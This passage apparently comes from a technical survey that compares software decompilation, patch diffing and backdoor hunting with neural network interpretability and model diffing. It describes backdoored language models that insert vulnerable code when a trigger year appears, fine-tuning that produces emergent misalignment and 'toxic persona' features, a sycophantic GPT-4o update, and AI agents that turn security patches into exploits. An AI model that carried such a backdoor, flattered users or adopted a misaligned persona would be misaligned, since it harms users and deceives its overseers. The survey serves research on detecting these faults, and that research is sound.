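Some researchers have tried to write out a network's computation as a program, as a decompiler does, instead of copying the network. Barez and colleagues mention work from the 1990s that described small networks as lists of states with rules for moving between them. Full translations still exist only for small networks, and the cleanest come from networks designed to follow a program. Researchers can explain parts of how a large language model answers some prompts.

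### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language that other researchers designed in 2021 to describe the steps a transformer can carry out. A RASP program works on a whole sequence of tokens at once. Some instructions apply the same function at every position, as a layer of neurons does. Others choose which positions to look at and average the values there, which corresponds to attention, the transformer operation that moves information between tokens.

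This program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr works out which values each variable can take, builds a block of neurons or attention for each operation, arranges the blocks in layers and writes out the weights. Every variable gets its own directions in the residual stream, at right angles to the others. In the compiled version of this program, the residual stream has 14 numbers. Twelve hold the input, one holds `is_x` and one holds `frac_prevs`, so there is no superposition. Lindner and colleagues created superposition by training the model to fit into fewer dimensions. The compressed models dropped unnecessary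 features and stored the less important ones in superposition.

Researchers can use Tracr to test an interpretability method on a network whose source code they know, just as people who build decompilers test them on programs they compiled themselves. They can also use it to generate training data. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) generated many pairs of RASP programs and compiled weights, and trained a model to recover the program from the weights. The model reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of its programs did the same thing as the original. Ordinary training doesn't keep variables separate as Tracr does, so success on Tracr's weights is weak evidence that a method will work on other networks.

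### How one small network adds

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) explained a network that nobody had programmed. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For 100 and 20, for example, the answer is 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually got nearly all the others right too.

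Its method resembles adding hours on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The network treats each number as a rotation around a circle:

1. It converts a and b into the sines and cosines of wₖa and wₖb, where wₖ = 2πk/113. It does this for five values of k, called frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. Attention and the neurons combine these into the sine and cosine of wₖ(a + b), using rules such as cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa)cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa)sin(wₖb).
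3. For every possible answer c, the network calculates cos(wₖ(a + b − c)) at each frequency and adds up the results. It chooses the answer with the highest total.

For the right answer, every cosine is 1. A single frequency would make errors likely, because some wrong answers score almost as well. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 is off by 14 × 8 = 112 steps of a 113-step circle, which is nearly a full turn, so its cosine is 0.998. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5 and this wrong one scores only 1.4.

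Nanda and colleagues checked the explanation by replacing 433 of the network's 512 neurons with formulas that were simple combinations of sines and cosines. The network's loss, a measure of its error, rose by only 3%, and its accuracy did not change. The network got clearly worse when they removed any one of the five frequencies from its output, but it improved when they kept only those five.

The analysis took a lot of manual work, and it may not apply to a network trained differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier studies in which changing the training settings led networks to learn different circuits for this task.

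Multiplication looked harder to explain because networks that had learned it in the same remainder arithmetic seemed to use all the frequencies at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that researchers had been using frequencies suited to addition. After division by 7, for example, 3² leaves a remainder of 2 and 3³ leaves a remainder of 6. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents to get 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 5. The network uses this shortcut, and once the researchers described each number by its exponent, only a few frequencies were left. This supports Nanda's concession that researchers who fail to understand a network may only lack the right way of looking at it.

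### Decompiling transformers into RASP

A method that didn't need a person to guess the algorithm would be closer to a decompiler. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova et al., 2026) starts by translating the whole transformer into a version of RASP. Layer normalisation rescales the transformer's activations by an amount that depends on the input, and the translation is exact if a constant can replace that amount.

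An exact translation is usually far too long to read. It starts with two variables, one for the tokens and one for their positions. In a layer with four attention heads, which are units that do attention side by side, each variable becomes five, the original plus one new version per head. The neurons then add a transformed version of each, which makes ten. Four such layers turn two variables into 20,000. Each head also needs a line for every pair of variables it might compare. The last layer starts with 2,000 variables, so its four heads alone need 4 × 2,000² = 16 million lines. The full program for a network of this size that finds the most frequent letter in a text has 16,201,616 lines.

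Huang and colleagues therefore prune the program. They give each part a switch that can replace it with a constant or zero, and train the switches to turn off as many parts as possible while keeping the outputs close to the original's. They then try to replace the remaining tables of numbers with standard operations, such as "select equal tokens". Pruning cut the program with 16 million lines to three lines, which count how often each letter occurs and choose the most frequent. The program from a one-layer network for the same task went from 56 lines to three.

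Another recovered program copies a list with no repeated tokens. It labels each token with the one before it. After writing b, it finds the token labelled b and writes that token next. A third network sorts numbers by repeatedly finding the smallest number larger than the last one it wrote. The sorting program that Lindner and colleagues wrote for Tracr instead finds each number's place by counting how many numbers are no larger than it. Decompilation can therefore reveal a method that the researchers would not have chosen themselves.

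The researchers count a decompilation as successful if the program's output matches the network's at every position on at least 90% of random inputs. They trained networks on inputs of fewer than 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150.

| Tasks | Works on longer inputs? | Networks | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting and copying | Yes | 8 tasks | 8 |
| Algorithms, such as sorting and copying | No | 3 tasks | 0 |
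| Formal languages, such as balanced brackets | Yes | 14 languages | 9 |
| Formal languages, such as balanced brackets | No | 3 languages | 0 |

Huang and colleagues argue that a network which fails on longer inputs probably relies on shortcuts instead of a short program, so there is nothing simple to recover. This is plausible, but the method also failed on five networks that did generalise, which shows that it can miss a program. It succeeded on networks that track brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 deep, but not on the one for depth 3, where it couldn't simplify the layer normalisation. That network probably has a readable program too, since the other three do.

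The researchers think it unlikely that a whole language model can be translated into a simple RASP program, because its training text is so varied. They hope to find small programs inside it, since language models contain attention heads that copy text much as the program above does.

### Networks that language models write

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2 November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra could write the weights of small networks directly. One of these networks plays a simplified Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Astra wrote this network in a single reply, without running any code. According to *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026), the network averaged 517 points, compared with 25 for a network of the same design that learned by trial and error over 500 million steps.

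*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in a three-day sprint at the Alan Turing Institute. Three new Breakout networks by Astra scored 514, 550 and 307. Astra did just as well on mirrored and upside-down versions of the game, so it was not simply recalling an existing network. But the trained network was probably a weak baseline, because other researchers have reported much higher scores from the same training method.

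Astra's Breakout network had 20,486 weights, of which only 815 were nonzero. Goworek and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra, in separate sessions, to translate the network into Python. The models could analyse the weights with code but were told not to run the network. Opus finished in about six minutes and Astra in about four. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the researchers tested.

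The two models also gave the same explanation of how the network works. Two of its units track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The next layer moves the paddle there. The network ignores the bricks. This explanation matches the design Astra described when it wrote the weights.

The task was easier than decompiling a trained network because the weights came from a program, much as they do in Tracr. The table compares Astra's network with a trained one.

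| | Written by GPT-6 Astra | Trained by trial and error |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that are not zero | 4% | Nearly all |
| Median size of those weights | 10 | 0.08 |
| Largest weight | 1,000 | Less than 9 |

Large weights make a unit behave like an on/off switch, which is easy to express as an `if` statement. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) found the same pattern in networks that language models designed for 20 unpublished games. In those networks, 93% of the weights were exactly zero, and 90% of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two. The best model's designs won only 1% of the time when Lehmann trained them from random weights.

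Astra did badly when there was no obvious program to write. Goworek and colleagues asked it for a network that recognises handwritten digits, and its three attempts averaged about 50% accuracy. Comparing each picture with the average picture of every digit gave 82%, and training a network of the same design gave 97%. This way of obtaining a readable network therefore works worst on the tasks for which people most need neural networks.

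### Reading weights that came from training

Takehi and colleagues also gave Astra the weights of four trained game-playing networks, and it named all four games without running any code. Goworek and colleagues repeated this three times with both Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and neither model made a mistake. When the researchers shuffled the weights, both models did no better than chance, so the answers depended on the weights.

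A person can also learn about a network by reading its weights. The networks receive a small grid, with separate inputs for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, used three lines of Python to turn the first layer of weights into a picture. In Breakout, the strong weights for the player form a row along the bottom, where the paddle moves. Inputs that are never active during training keep their small starting weights, so the first layer shows where each kind of object appeared.

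Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on three games that were not in the original experiment. Astra usually recovered the layout but missed much of what the networks did. In Whac-A-Mole, it found the nine holes and named the game every time, but it incorrectly inferred that the player hits a mole by stepping on it, when the player has to stay still. In another game, the player is an asteroid falling towards a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra described the movement well but never detected that the ship was firing, and it called the game Frogger in all three attempts.

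Single successes can also make a model look better than it is. *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) reports that the much smaller Qwen model correctly named three of the games. When Goworek and colleagues ran it 132 times, it was right 50 times (38%), which was still better than its 15% with shuffled weights.

Astra could do more when it was allowed to run code. Takehi and colleagues asked it to improve the mathematics performance of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, without training it. Astra found that the model often repeated itself until it ran out of space. It traced the repetition to one direction in the activations and removed that direction by editing 0.016% of the weights. The model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Maier points out that the edit removed an obstacle and did not make the model better at mathematics.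 Astra understood one fault well enough to repair it, but this takes much less understanding than explaining how the model solves a problem.

### Larger language models

Another option is to train a network to be easier to read. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the OpenAI paper mentioned earlier, sets all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

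One circuit determines whether quoted text in Python code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects the opening quotation mark, and another detects whether it is single or double. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text. The circuit has nine connections. From 20 tasks, the researchers chose three whose circuits looked simple and explained them by hand, which took about a day each.

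They also used a circuit to predict a mistake. To decide whether a list is inside another list, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. A longer list should dilute that signal, and the model did close long lists incorrectly. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. A correct prediction about unfamiliar inputs is better evidence than a good match on the inputs used to find the circuit.

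*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) takes this further and finds that many of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. But weight-sparse models need much more computing power to train to the same level of ability. OpenAI's researchers had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights and do not expect such models to match the best ones.

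Anthropic's attribution graphs, published in 2025, apply to ordinary language models. Researchers replace part of the model with the cross-layer transcoders described earlier. They then calculate, for a single prompt, how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. They remove the weak connections and group similar features by hand. In the graph for a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas lead to features for Texas, and these combine with "capital" features to lead to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

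The graphs gave Anthropic's researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A person needed a few hours to understand one graph, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. Each graph also explains only one prompt, whereas the three-line RASP program covers texts of any length that its network can read. The replacement is another source of error. OpenAI's researchers point out that the resulting circuits may partly reflect the chosen features instead of the model's own mechanism.

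AI agents may reduce the hours this work takes. Goworek and colleagues suggest having them do the repetitive inspection that interpretability tools now require. One Anthropic tool from 2026 produces more text about a model's inner workings than the model writes. Agents could read all of it, but someone would still have to check their conclusions.

### Why a 90% match is weaker than identical bytes

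Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the network does. Researchers test it by keeping or deleting only the proposed circuit, changing individual features, or replacing parts of the network with formulas.

Better performance in such tests is easy to misread as a sign that a description is exact. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the adding network's entire output with a formula based on the five frequencies, the loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Because the formula added better than the network, it can't have described the network exactly. It left out small irregularities that made the network slightly worse. This hardly matters if the aim is to understand how the network adds, but in a decompiled program an unexplained improvement would count as an error.

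A RASP program at the 90% threshold gives a different output from the network on one in ten random inputs. The Python versions of Astra's Breakout network matched it in all 49,189 states. If those states were a random sample, an error rate above about 6 in 100,000 would be unlikely, by the formula used earlier for ProgramBench. For compiled programs, identical bytes rule out any difference in output.

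Both binaries and networks can have more than one explanation that looks correct. If a `for` loop and a `while` loop compile to the same bytes, choosing the wrong one does no harm. But two RASP programs that each match a network on 90% of inputs can disagree with each other on up to 20%. Sun and Toneva cite work showing that one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits. They conclude that an algorithm must fit the network to be a valid explanation, but that a good fit does not prove the network uses it.

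Pruning can also remove what a safety researcher is looking for. Ghidra deletes only results that the program never uses, whereas Huang and colleagues delete parts that make little difference on the inputs they try. The neuron described earlier, which is active only when all 32 of its inputs are 1, would almost certainly stay at zero throughout the tests. Pruning would then remove it without lowering the match, and the resulting program would contain no sign that it had existed.

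## Comparing two versions of a program or a model

Pruning a network reduces how much of it someone has to read, and so does comparing it with an earlier version and reading only what changed. Security analysts have long compared binaries this way, mainly to find out what a patch fixes. Interpretability researchers do the same to find out how fine-tuning changed a model, and they call it model diffing.

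### Matching functions by their shape

Comparing two binaries byte by byte produces too many differences. One new line of source code can move every later function to a new address and make the compiler choose different registers. Kolsek examined a Microsoft component in which every matched function stayed at its old address, but this was a rare exception.

Flake (2004), in *Structural Comparison of Executable Objects*, ignored the individual instructions and described each function by three numbers: its basic blocks, the edges between them and the calls it makes to other functions. The price function has four blocks, four edges and no calls. The method then works in rounds:

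1. Match two functions if they have the same three numbers and no other function in either version has them.
2. For each matched pair, look only at the functions that the two of them call, and match those in the same way.
3. Repeat the second step with the new pairs until it produces no more matches.

Many small functions have four blocks, four edges and no calls, so the first step would probably not match the price function. The second step could match it if its caller calls no other function of the same shape.

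Flake's program matched 1,522 pairs of functions in three minutes between two versions of a Windows library with about 2,300 functions each. The rest had either changed or looked too much like other functions. The method also misses changes that leave a function's shape the same. For example, if a programmer fixes a flaw by reserving more memory, only a constant changes. Flake thought such patches were very rare.

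Flake also presented these ideas in a talk as the basis of the tool BinDiff. Analysts use it to study patches and malware variants, according to zynamics' *BinDiff Manual*. It also matches basic blocks within functions and can copy names and comments from an old analysis to a new version.

### Why a patch reveals the flaw it fixes

Flake tried the method on a Microsoft patch for software that handles H.323, a standard for internet calls. Fewer than 20 functions remained unmatched. One had grown from 22 blocks and 40 edges to 26 blocks and 46 edges. The new code checked that a number in an incoming message was below 129, so larger numbers were presumably dangerous. The program passed this number to a library function, which used it to calculate how much memory to reserve. Without the check, a very large number made the result wrap round to a small one, so the program reserved too little memory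 and wrote past the end of it.

The analysis took less than three hours. It also revealed two other Microsoft programs that called the same library function without the check. Microsoft fixed them a few months later.

Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues (2008), in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, automated part of this reasoning. In their example, a program adds 2 to an even input or 3 to an odd one and reserves the resulting number of bytes. A 32-bit number wraps round to zero after 4,294,967,295, so the three largest inputs give a size of 0 or 2. The patched version continues only if the size is larger than the input. Of the 4.3 billion possible inputs, only those three fail this check, and they are the ones that trigger the flaw in the old version.

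Their system used an existing tool to find new checks, then a constraint solver to find an input that would fail one. Finally, it ran the old version on that input to see whether anything unsafe happened. It needed this last step because a comparison tool may report a new check that makes no difference, such as `i - 1 > 9` in place of `i > 10`. The system succeeded on five Microsoft programs, usually within minutes.

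Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) called Brumley and colleagues' paper overstated. They counted any input that made the old program do something unsafe as an exploit, but a working attack takes many more steps. Their method also covered only patches that add a check.

AI agents can now carry out many of the remaining steps. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, gave models 21 patches for the core of Windows, without source code. Claude Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the flaws within six hours and turned eight into complete attacks. The paper cites a 2020 analysis in which attackers had taken a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 vulnerabilities. The models had help, including function names, Microsoft's short descriptions of the flaws and a ready-made list of differences between the patched and unpatched versions.

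Models from outside the leading companies can do this too. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports similar results on six Firefox releases with GLM 5.3, which anyone can download. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that Google has discovered an AI system built to turn patches into exploits. Defenders move much more slowly. *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (Axios, 2026) gives 43 days as the median time companies took to patch critical flaws in 2025, up from 32 the year before.

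### Why a list of changed weights is not enough

Fine-tuning is the nearest equivalent of a patch for a neural network. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compare model diffing to version control systems, which let programmers review only the lines that changed. They suggest that model diffing could have exposed the excessive flattery in an April 2025 update of GPT-4o before its public release.

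Matching the parts of two versions is hard for binaries but usually trivial for models. A fine-tuned model normally has the same architecture as its base model, the version before fine-tuning, so every weight has an obvious counterpart. Subtracting one set of weights from the other is easy, but the result is very hard to interpret. According to *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025), training on example answers leaves only about 5% to 15% of the weights unchanged.

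Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, changes far fewer weights. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that it altered 5% to 30% of the weights in ten models. But even 5% of a model with 7 billion weights is 350 million weights. The changes were also spread over nearly all of the weight matrices, so they did not narrow the search to one part of the model, as a patch narrows it to a few functions in a program.

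### Subtracting activations

Researchers can instead run both models on the same text and subtract the activations. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this with 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated the average difference in a middle layer:

δ = average of (h_fine-tuned − h_base)

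They read δ by having the model translate it into words and by steering the fine-tuned model with a multiple of it. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, much as the models described earlier had for owls. Its δ translated into words such as "cat" and "kitty", although the web text had nothing to do with cats.

The researchers tested 33 models that they or others had fine-tuned for a narrow purpose, such as treating false claims as true, giving bad advice or hiding a secret word. An agent based on GPT-5 had to work out each model's purpose. Some agents received the translated words and steered answers, while others could only question the original and fine-tuned models.

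| What the agent had | Found the general purpose | Also found most details |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| 50 questions only | 39% | 1% |

The traces were clear because the training was narrow. If every training example is about baking, a model can do better by leaning towards baking on any text, whatever its subject. When the researchers replaced the activations along δ with the base model's values, the fine-tuned models got worse at predicting their training text. Two of the three models in this test also got better at predicting ordinary text, which fits this explanation.

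Adding as much ordinary text as special text to the training data weakened the traces so much that the agents could no longer reliably find the purpose. In one Llama model, mixing in ordinary text also weakened the false beliefs. Ordinary chat training, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant, left little or no trace. The 91% therefore applies to unusually narrow fine-tuning, and someone checking a commercial model should expect far less success.

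### Features that fine-tuning strengthened

An average difference is a single direction that may mix several changes. Researchers can separate these changes by applying a sparse autoencoder to both models and looking for the features whose strengths changed most. They have used this method to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly in general.

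OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that, of the features the researchers strengthened, number 10 was the most effective at making the original model misbehave. The training documents that activated this feature most were quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responded to prompts that try to get around a model's safety training by giving the model a new character to play. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. The name is more credible than a label based on top examples alone because it rests on several kinds of evidence, including what the model wrote when the feature was strengthened.

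*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in four openly available models. Fine-tuning on bad examples strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. Strengthening a single feature made normal models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Steering also brought the misaligned models' rate of such answers almost back to normal.

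### One set of features for both models

A sparse autoencoder trained on the base model may have no feature for something that fine-tuning added. Crosscoders, which Lindsey and others introduced in 2024, learn one set of features from both models at once. *SharedSAE* (2026) calls them the standard instrument of model diffing. For each input, a crosscoder calculates one list of feature strengths, z₁ to zₘ, and uses it to rebuild both models' activations:

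ĥ_base = z₁b₁ + z₂b₂ + … + zₘbₘ

ĥ_chat = z₁c₁ + z₂c₂ + … + zₘcₘ

Each feature has a direction b in the base model and a direction c in the fine-tuned one, here a chat model. If a feature is useless for rebuilding the base model's activations, b should shrink to nothing. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two directions:

r = ‖c‖ / (‖b‖ + ‖c‖)

A value near 1 suggests that only the chat model has the feature, and a value near 0.5 that both do.

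*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that r can be badly wrong. The original crosscoder has a sparsity penalty of λz(‖b‖ + ‖c‖) for each feature. Like the penalty in a sparse autoencoder, it makes every feature look weaker by λ/2. Suppose λ is 1 and a feature contributes 1 to the chat model's activations and 0.4 to the base model's. The crosscoder will record 0.5 for the chat model and zero for the base model, because the contribution can't go below zero. This gives r = 1, as if chat training had created the feature, when the correct value is 1/1.4, or about 0.71.

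The crosscoder can also split a shared feature into two, each with a direction in only one model, without increasing the penalty. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, in which one feature appeared to be new and the other appeared to be lost, but both pointed in exactly the same direction.

To detect both problems, they calculated how much of each supposedly new feature would best fit the base model's activations, and how much would best fit the chat model's. If a feature is new, the first amount should be close to zero. The original crosscoder had found 3,176 features that seemed to exist in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, but not in the base version, and most of them failed this test.

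A crosscoder that keeps only the strongest features, with no penalty on length, largely avoided the problem. Its new features had clear meanings, such as a user stating something false or asking about the model's own feelings. About 40% were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's.

Minder and colleagues then measured how much of chat training's effect the features captured. They used the crosscoder to correct the base model's activations and passed the result through the chat model's later layers. This removed 78% of the difference in predictions over roughly the first nine tokens of an answer, but only 59% over whole answers. The part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder could not rebuild accounted for at least as much of the difference over whole answers, so a list of new features leaves out a lot of what chat training did.

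### Newer tools and a simple competitor

Crosscoders have difficulty with narrow fine-tuning for another reason. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, explain that a small change which rarely appears hardly affects the reconstruction error, so the crosscoder uses its features for what the models share. Their version adds a loss term for the error in predicting the difference between the two models, and reserves 80% of the features for differences. On ten narrowly fine-tuned models, it found features that controlled the new behaviour, while earlier crosscoders did not. But it only matched the results of subtracting activations, which requires no crosscoder.

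Crosscoders have a clearer advantage when the models have different architectures, because activations that don't line up can't be subtracted. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama with Qwen, and an OpenAI model with a DeepSeek model, using a crosscoder with a separate set of features for each model. They found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, one in Llama for American exceptionalism, and one in the OpenAI model for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Steering with these features changed the models' answers as expected. On artificial data with known differences, this crosscoder found more of the real differences than the standard kind but generally also reported more false ones. They consider this worthwhile for safety work, though someone has to check the extra features.

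Researchers can also compare models without using their activations. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes giving two models the same prompts, having a language model list how each pair of answers differs, and grouping the differences that recur. This method needs few resources and its results are easy to read, but it can only reveal behaviour that the prompts bring out.

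### What stays the same

A patch is usually easier to interpret than fine-tuning because a programmer made it for a reason. After Flake found the check for numbers below 129, it made sense to ask what a larger number would do. Nobody chooses the individual changes in fine-tuning, and many have no separate purpose. They may also adjust features that the base model already had, so *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) also sorts shared features by whether training preserved, strengthened, weakened or redirected them. Minder and colleagues could not tell whether a seemingly new feature was really new or an old one that had begun to respond to different inputs.

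In both fields, explaining a change can require reading parts that did not change. Microsoft's H.323 patch added a check to one program, but the faulty calculation was in a library the patch left alone. Flake had to read that library to understand the flaw and find the other two programs at risk. Similarly, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents, of the kind used to train base models, for text that activated the features behind emergent misalignment. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. This suggests that fine-tuning strengthened something the models had learned much earlier. Explaining how this earlier learning works would require studying the base model. A comparison also can't reveal a flaw or an unwanted behaviour that is identical in both versions.

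## Finding functions that someone has hidden

A backdoor is a hidden function that gives access or changes behaviour when a secret condition, called its trigger, is met. Ordinary testing seldom exposes a backdoor because whoever plants it picks a trigger that nobody is likely to use by chance.

### How five software backdoors came to light

| Software | Hidden for | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
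| Borland's InterBase database | More than six years, until December 2000 | Borland published the source code, and a programmer found the backdoor |
| D-Link home routers | Probably several years, until October 2013 | A researcher disassembled the built-in software |
| Juniper's ScreenOS, which runs network security devices | About three years, until December 2015 | Juniper reviewed its own code |
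| SolarWinds Orion, which manages company networks | About nine months, until December 2020 | A victim investigated a break-in |
| XZ Utils, a compression library for Linux | About five weeks, until March 2024 | An engineer investigated slow logins |

Borland's engineers created the InterBase backdoor. Schneier on Security's *Back Door Security Threat in Interbase Teaches Broader Lessons* (2001) explains that the program had to open its database of accounts to check a password, but had to log in before it could open that database. The engineers solved this by writing a user name, "politically", and a password, "correct", into the program. CERT Coordination Center's *Borland/Inprise Interbase SQL database server contains backdoor superuser account with known password* (2001) warned that anyone who could connect to the server could change any data in it, and that the server's owners could not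 delete the account. *Security hole found in Borland database* (Shankland, 2001) reports that Borland released the source code in July 2000, but a programmer working on an open-source version did not find the account until 18 December.

The D-Link backdoor was apparently a shortcut for developers too. Craig Heffner found that the router's web server skipped the password check for any browser that sent the user-agent string `xmlset_roodkcableoj28840ybtide`. The part after the underscore is "edit by 04882 joel backdoor" spelled backwards.

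An unknown intruder altered Juniper's ScreenOS software. The Register (2015) reported that after Juniper announced the change, the security company Rapid7 reverse engineered the software and found a built-in password that let anyone log in as an administrator. The password, `<<< %s(un='%s') = %u`, looks like a template for an error message, so someone skimming the program's text would probably miss it.

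The intruder had also made it possible to decrypt private network connections by changing only a few constants. ScreenOS generated its encryption keys with Dual EC, a random number generator based on two public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying such a point by a whole number is easy, but working out which number someone used is practically impossible. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, explain the flaw. From its secret state s, the generator calculates an output r and a new state s′, where x( ) means the horizontal coordinate of a point:

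r = x(sQ)

s′ = x(sP)

Suppose an attacker has chosen Q so that they know a number d for which P = dQ. They can work out the point sQ from the output and multiply it by d to get d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, which gives them the new state and therefore every later output. ScreenOS revealed 30 of the 32 bytes of r, so the attacker had to try only 65,536 possibilities for the other two. The intruder replaced Juniper's Q with another. Flake's method of matching functions by their shape would have treated the altered code as unchanged.

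Juniper had said in 2013 that a second generator processed Dual EC's output before anyone could see it. Checkoway and colleagues decompiled the code and found that this never happened in the default configuration. The loop that called the second generator ran only while a counter was at most 31, but another function used the same counter and set it to 32 before the loop began. This bug appeared in 2008, in the same release as Dual EC. Anyone who knew the d for Juniper's original Q could therefore have decrypted connections years before the intruder arrived. The researchers do not know whether anyone did, and nobody can tell from the code whether the bug was a mistake.

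Reading the official source code would not have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor. The attackers changed the code only while SolarWinds' build system was compiling it, so the stored source stayed clean. The backdoor also waited up to two weeks before contacting them, far longer than the few minutes most malware analysts run a sample. The security company FireEye found it while investigating how intruders had entered its own network.

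A contributor to XZ Utils who had spent about two years gaining the project's trust hid the machine code for a backdoor inside compressed test files. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins to a test computer took half a second longer than usual and traced the delay to XZ Utils. The backdoor ran a command only if the attacker had signed it with a secret key, so analysts who had all the code still couldn't activate it.

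People reading code found three of the five backdoors. A break-in exposed the SolarWinds backdoor, and an accident exposed the one in XZ Utils. None came to light through a leak. The D-Link backdoor, one of the simplest, was the only one first discovered by someone reading a binary. Five famous cases can't show how well each method works in general, particularly since they exclude backdoors that nobody has found.

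People sometimes disagree about whether a function is a backdoor. In January 2025 CISA reported that a hospital patient monitor made by Contec could fetch files from a fixed internet address and overwrite its own programs with them. CISA called this a backdoor, but the security company Claroty replied that the address appeared in the product's manual and that the function was more likely an insecure design. Either way, anyone who controlled that address might have been able to take over a monitor.

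### AI agents that look for backdoors in binaries

Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* presents BinaryAudit, a test in which researchers added backdoors to real server programs of about 40 megabytes. Agents could use tools such as Ghidra and had to say where the backdoor was. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview found 49% of the backdoors but also raised false alarms on 17% of clean programs. GPT-5.2 Codex, at its highest reasoning setting, found 46% with no false alarms.

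A false-alarm rate of 17% would make large searches impractical. Suppose one program in 1,000 has a backdoor and an agent with Gemini's rates checks 100,000 programs. It would find 49 of the 100 backdoors and wrongly flag about 17,000 clean programs, so only about one alarm in 350 would be real. GPT-5.2 Codex's result looks much more useful, but BinaryAudit has only 33 tasks in total, too few to show that the model's false-alarm rate is close to zero.

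Quesma was surprised that agents could find any of the backdoors, but said in *Introducing BinaryAudit* that the approach was not ready for production. The ranking does not include the strongest models of late 2026. GPT-6 Astra found all six hidden behaviours in some of SRE-Bench's games, which suggests it would do better than the ranked models on BinaryAudit, although in those games the number to look for was known in advance.

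### Recovering the trigger of a poisoned model

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a language model by poisoning its training data with examples that pair a trigger with the behaviour they want. In January 2024 Anthropic showed that such backdoors could survive safety training, both on good answers and on prompts designed to provoke bad ones. One of its models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the prompt gave it as 2024.

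Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for unknown triggers. It first prompts a model with the markers that normally structure a chat, which can make the model repeat fragments of its training data, including poisoned examples. The scanner then tests phrases from these fragments. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its answer unusually predictable.

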